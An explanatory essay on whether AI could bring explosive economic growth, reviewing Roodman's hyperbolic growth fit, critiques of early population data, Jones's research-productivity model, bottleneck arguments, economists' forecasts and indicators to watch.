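In a 2020 essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted a more flexible curve to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The curve's growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power *B*. Growth is exponential if *B* is 0 and follows Kremer's equation if *B* is 1. Roodman's estimate is about 0.55, which means that each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. If the first takes 20 years, the next two take about 14 and 9, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 63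 years in total. Any *B* above 0 therefore leads to infinite output at a finite date. Roodman's central estimate of that date was 2047, which he treated as a sign that the model leaves something out.

### The data before 1700

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) argues that the early data are too poor to support such a curve. Most of Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single source, an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The output figures are hardly independent of these population figures. In one version of his estimates, DeLong's *Estimating World GDP* (1998) calculates early income per person by assuming a fixed relationship with population growth, so that series largely repeats the population estimates.

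Even at face value, Kremer's figures don't accelerate smoothly. The growth rates below are calculated from them.

| Period | World population at the start (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 | 0.004% |
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 | 0.06% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 | 0.12% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1600 | 265 | 0.12% |
| 1600–1800 | 545 | 0.25% |
| 1800–1900 | 900 | 0.59% |
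| 1900–1960 | 1,625 | 1.0% |

World population grew no faster between 1000 and 1600 than in the last thousand years BC, although it was five times as large. Kremer attributes the slow growth to disasters such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquests. Garfinkel thinks growth may instead have sped up just twice, with farming and around the Industrial Revolution.

In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel reports fitting a curve like Roodman's to the population data up to 1700. The 95% range for the exponent ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes plain exponential growth and excludes Kremer's value of 1. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that growth must have sped up at some point before 1700. If the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it by 13,000, but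 the estimates show it multiplied by about 42. This calculation doesn't establish whether the speed-up was gradual or sudden.

Roodman partly conceded that growth may well speed up in bursts, since his model, when fitted only to data up to 1700, gave about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as it was in 1820. He also noted that if Hanson's bursts keep coming, each faster than the last, they lead to a singularity too. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, concluded that accelerating growth fits the historical record reasonably well, though ambiguously.

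The record since 1960 is much clearer. World output grew about 5% a year in the 1960s and grows about 3% a year now, whereas an accelerating trend would have made growth far faster. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* attributes the slowdown in part to lower population growth and suggests that machine intelligence could change this by substituting for human labour.

### How AI could restore the feedback

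In the old feedback loop, extra output supported more people, some of whom had ideas that raised output further. The loop stopped when richer parents began to have fewer children. People could still invest output in tractors and factories, but these didn't produce new ideas and needed workers to run them, so each additional machine added less output when the number of workers didn't grow.

Suppose AI and robots could do everything a human worker does, and a machine worker, including its computer and power supply, costs $100,000 and produces $50,000 a year after upkeep. If owners spend 60% of that on more machine workers, the number of machines and their output both grow by 30% a year, even without new ideas. If the machines also do research and halve their own cost, the growth rate rises to 60%.

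The standard objection is that ideas get harder to find. Jones made it in 1995, pointing out that the number of American research scientists and engineers had grown about fivefold since 1950. By Kremer's simplest equation, technology should then have improved five times as fast, but its growth rate had not risen. Jones proposed instead that

yearly increase in *A* = *g* × *p* × *A*^*φ*

where *p* is now the number of researchers. If *φ* is 1, this is Kremer's equation. If it is lower, each 1% improvement takes more research than the last, and technology settles at a growth rate of *n*/(1 − *φ*), where *n* is the growth rate of research effort. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues estimated that American research effort had grown 4.3% a year since the 1930s and that 1 − *φ* is about 3.1. The formula then gives technological growth of 1.4% a year.

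This explains how growth could stay steady while research expanded, but it also weakens the case for using the 2% trend as a default forecast. On these figures, research effort has to double every 16 years to keep technology improving at the same pace. A country with a shrinking population can't do that for long, so without AI, growth should eventually fall below 2%.

Nor do harder ideas necessarily prevent an explosion. In Kremer's paper, a Malthusian population that follows Jones's equation still grows at a rate proportional to a power of its size. When the economy also uses capital, that power is

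1 − *γ*(1 − *φ*)

where *γ* is the share of output that goes to things nobody can make more of, such as land. Put machine workers in place of people, with *γ* at 0.1 and 1 − *φ* at 3.1, and the power is 0.69. Growth speeds up as long as this number is above zero. If land and minerals took a third of output, it would be slightly below zero and growth would slow. The result also depends on machines replacing people in all kinds of work.

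### Why slow tasks could hold growth down

If machines can't do all the work, the remaining human tasks limit the total. Suppose the economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, AI takes over a share *f* of today's working time, and it does that work *k* times as fast. Output then rises by a factor of

1/[(1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*]

If AI does half the work instantly and for free, everyone can move to the other half, and output at most doubles. A doubling spread over twenty years adds about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth. Growth of 30% a year for ten years multiplies output by almost 14, so AI would have to take over about 93% of today's working time. If that growth lasted twenty years, AI would have to take over 99.5%.

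Farming is the usual historical example of automation that didn't speed up economic growth. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Machines took over most of the work, but growth stayed near 2% a year because people can eat only so much and spent the savings on things that were harder to mechanise. Electricity and computers also changed how people lived without visibly shifting the growth trend.

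People who expect explosive growth reply that the assumption of fixed proportions is too strict, since people can switch to whatever AI makes cheap. They also argue that earlier technologies are a poor guide because none could do research or replace workers across the economy. The limit disappears if AI eventually does everything, and a company that makes robots has a strong incentive to work on whatever task is holding up production.

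The sceptics' best argument is that some processes are slow. Power stations take years to build, and a drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years no matter how capable its designers are. Customers may also prefer a human nurse or judge. These are strong reasons to doubt that growth would reach 30% soon after AI learns to do office work, but they weaken as machines learn to build and run other machines. Electricity and computers can support either side, because they may have kept growth from falling below 2%, and AI may do the same.

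### Surveys, models and productivity figures

Most economists expect growth to stay close to the old trend. In a survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026, the typical economist forecast American growth of about 2.5% a year, and roughly 3% to 4% even if AI advanced rapidly. At 3.5%, output doubles every 20 years. That would be a historic improvement, but it is much closer to the growth implied by the bottleneck argument than to an explosion. Economists were also slow to recognise the productivity break of the 1990s, which was much smaller than an explosion would be, so their agreement is only limited evidence that one won't happen.

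AI researchers give very different dates for similar milestones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports two medians from the latest large survey. Researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour only in 2116. The paper attributes the gap to the time it takes to put a technology to use. However, both questions were about what would be feasible, ignoring adoption, so much of the 69-year difference probably comes from the wording. The survey also dates from 2023, before the first reasoning models. Prediction markets and forecasts based on computing power now mostly point to the 2030s.

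Growth models differ even more. In a 2025 paper, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated the effect of AI on American productivity over ten years:

1. AI can affect about 20% of the work in the economy.
2. Companies will find it profitable to automate about 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work.
3. Doing so cuts the cost of that work by about 14%, which raises productivity by 0.66% in total, or less than 0.07% a year.

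The multiplication is sound, but the inputs came from studies of 2023 AI. If AI could profitably do half of all work at half the cost, the same method would give 25% growth over ten years, or about 2.3% a year. The method also leaves out any effect of AI on research. Epoch AI's GATE model, also from 2025, includes the reinvestment loop and lets AI take over more tasks as computing power grows. Its growth rates pass 20% a year before AI can do every task. Each model's result depends largely on assumptions about what AI would be able to do.

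Productivity figures don't yet show a break. American output per hour grew about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and about 2% a year from 2019 to 2025, the latter close to its average since the Second World War. Investors didn't seem to be betting on a break either. People who expect to be far richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them much higher interest. In 2025 the US government could still borrow for thirty years at about 2.5% above inflation. Investors may be wrong, as buyers of mortgage securities were in 2005.

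### What to watch

A very large break would show up in total growth immediately, but a modest one would take many years to detect. American growth per person varies by about two percentage points from year to year, so a jump from 2% to 10% would stand out in its first year. An increase from 2% to 3% would take about 16 years of data to reach two standard errors.

Growth in the automated part of the economy should give earlier warning than total growth. Christiano describes a sector that doubles every year or two. If it doubles every 18 months and makes up 1% of the economy, it adds about 0.6 percentage points to total growth, which nobody could distinguish from an ordinary good year. At 10% of the economy, it adds almost six points. If the rest of the economy grows at 2%, the sector takes a little over five years to go from 1% to 10%, so someone who measured it separately would have that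 long to prepare.

The measure has to be AI's share of spending, because the amount of work AI does could be misleading. The world's computing power has grown many millionfold, but its price has fallen almost as fast, so computers remain a small part of the economy. If AI follows the same path, its share will level off even as the amount of work it does keeps growing rapidly, and economic growth could stay on its 2% trend. Both Hanson's and Kremer's kinds of acceleration require AI's share to keep rising.

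Wages would help distinguish a bottleneck from full replacement. If a few tasks that only humans can do limit output, employers will bid up the pay of people who can do them. If machines can do those tasks too, nobody will pay a person much more than the machine costs, and most income will go to the machines' owners.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters with long timelines should reconsider them if AI completes software projects that take several weeks on its own or does more than half of AI research. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic is evidence of this kind, but it concerns only the link from AI to ideas. The other link, from output to more machine workers, depends on how fast people can build chip factories and power stations. If AI speeds up software research but construction takes as long as before, the feedback will be much weaker than in Kremer's equation.
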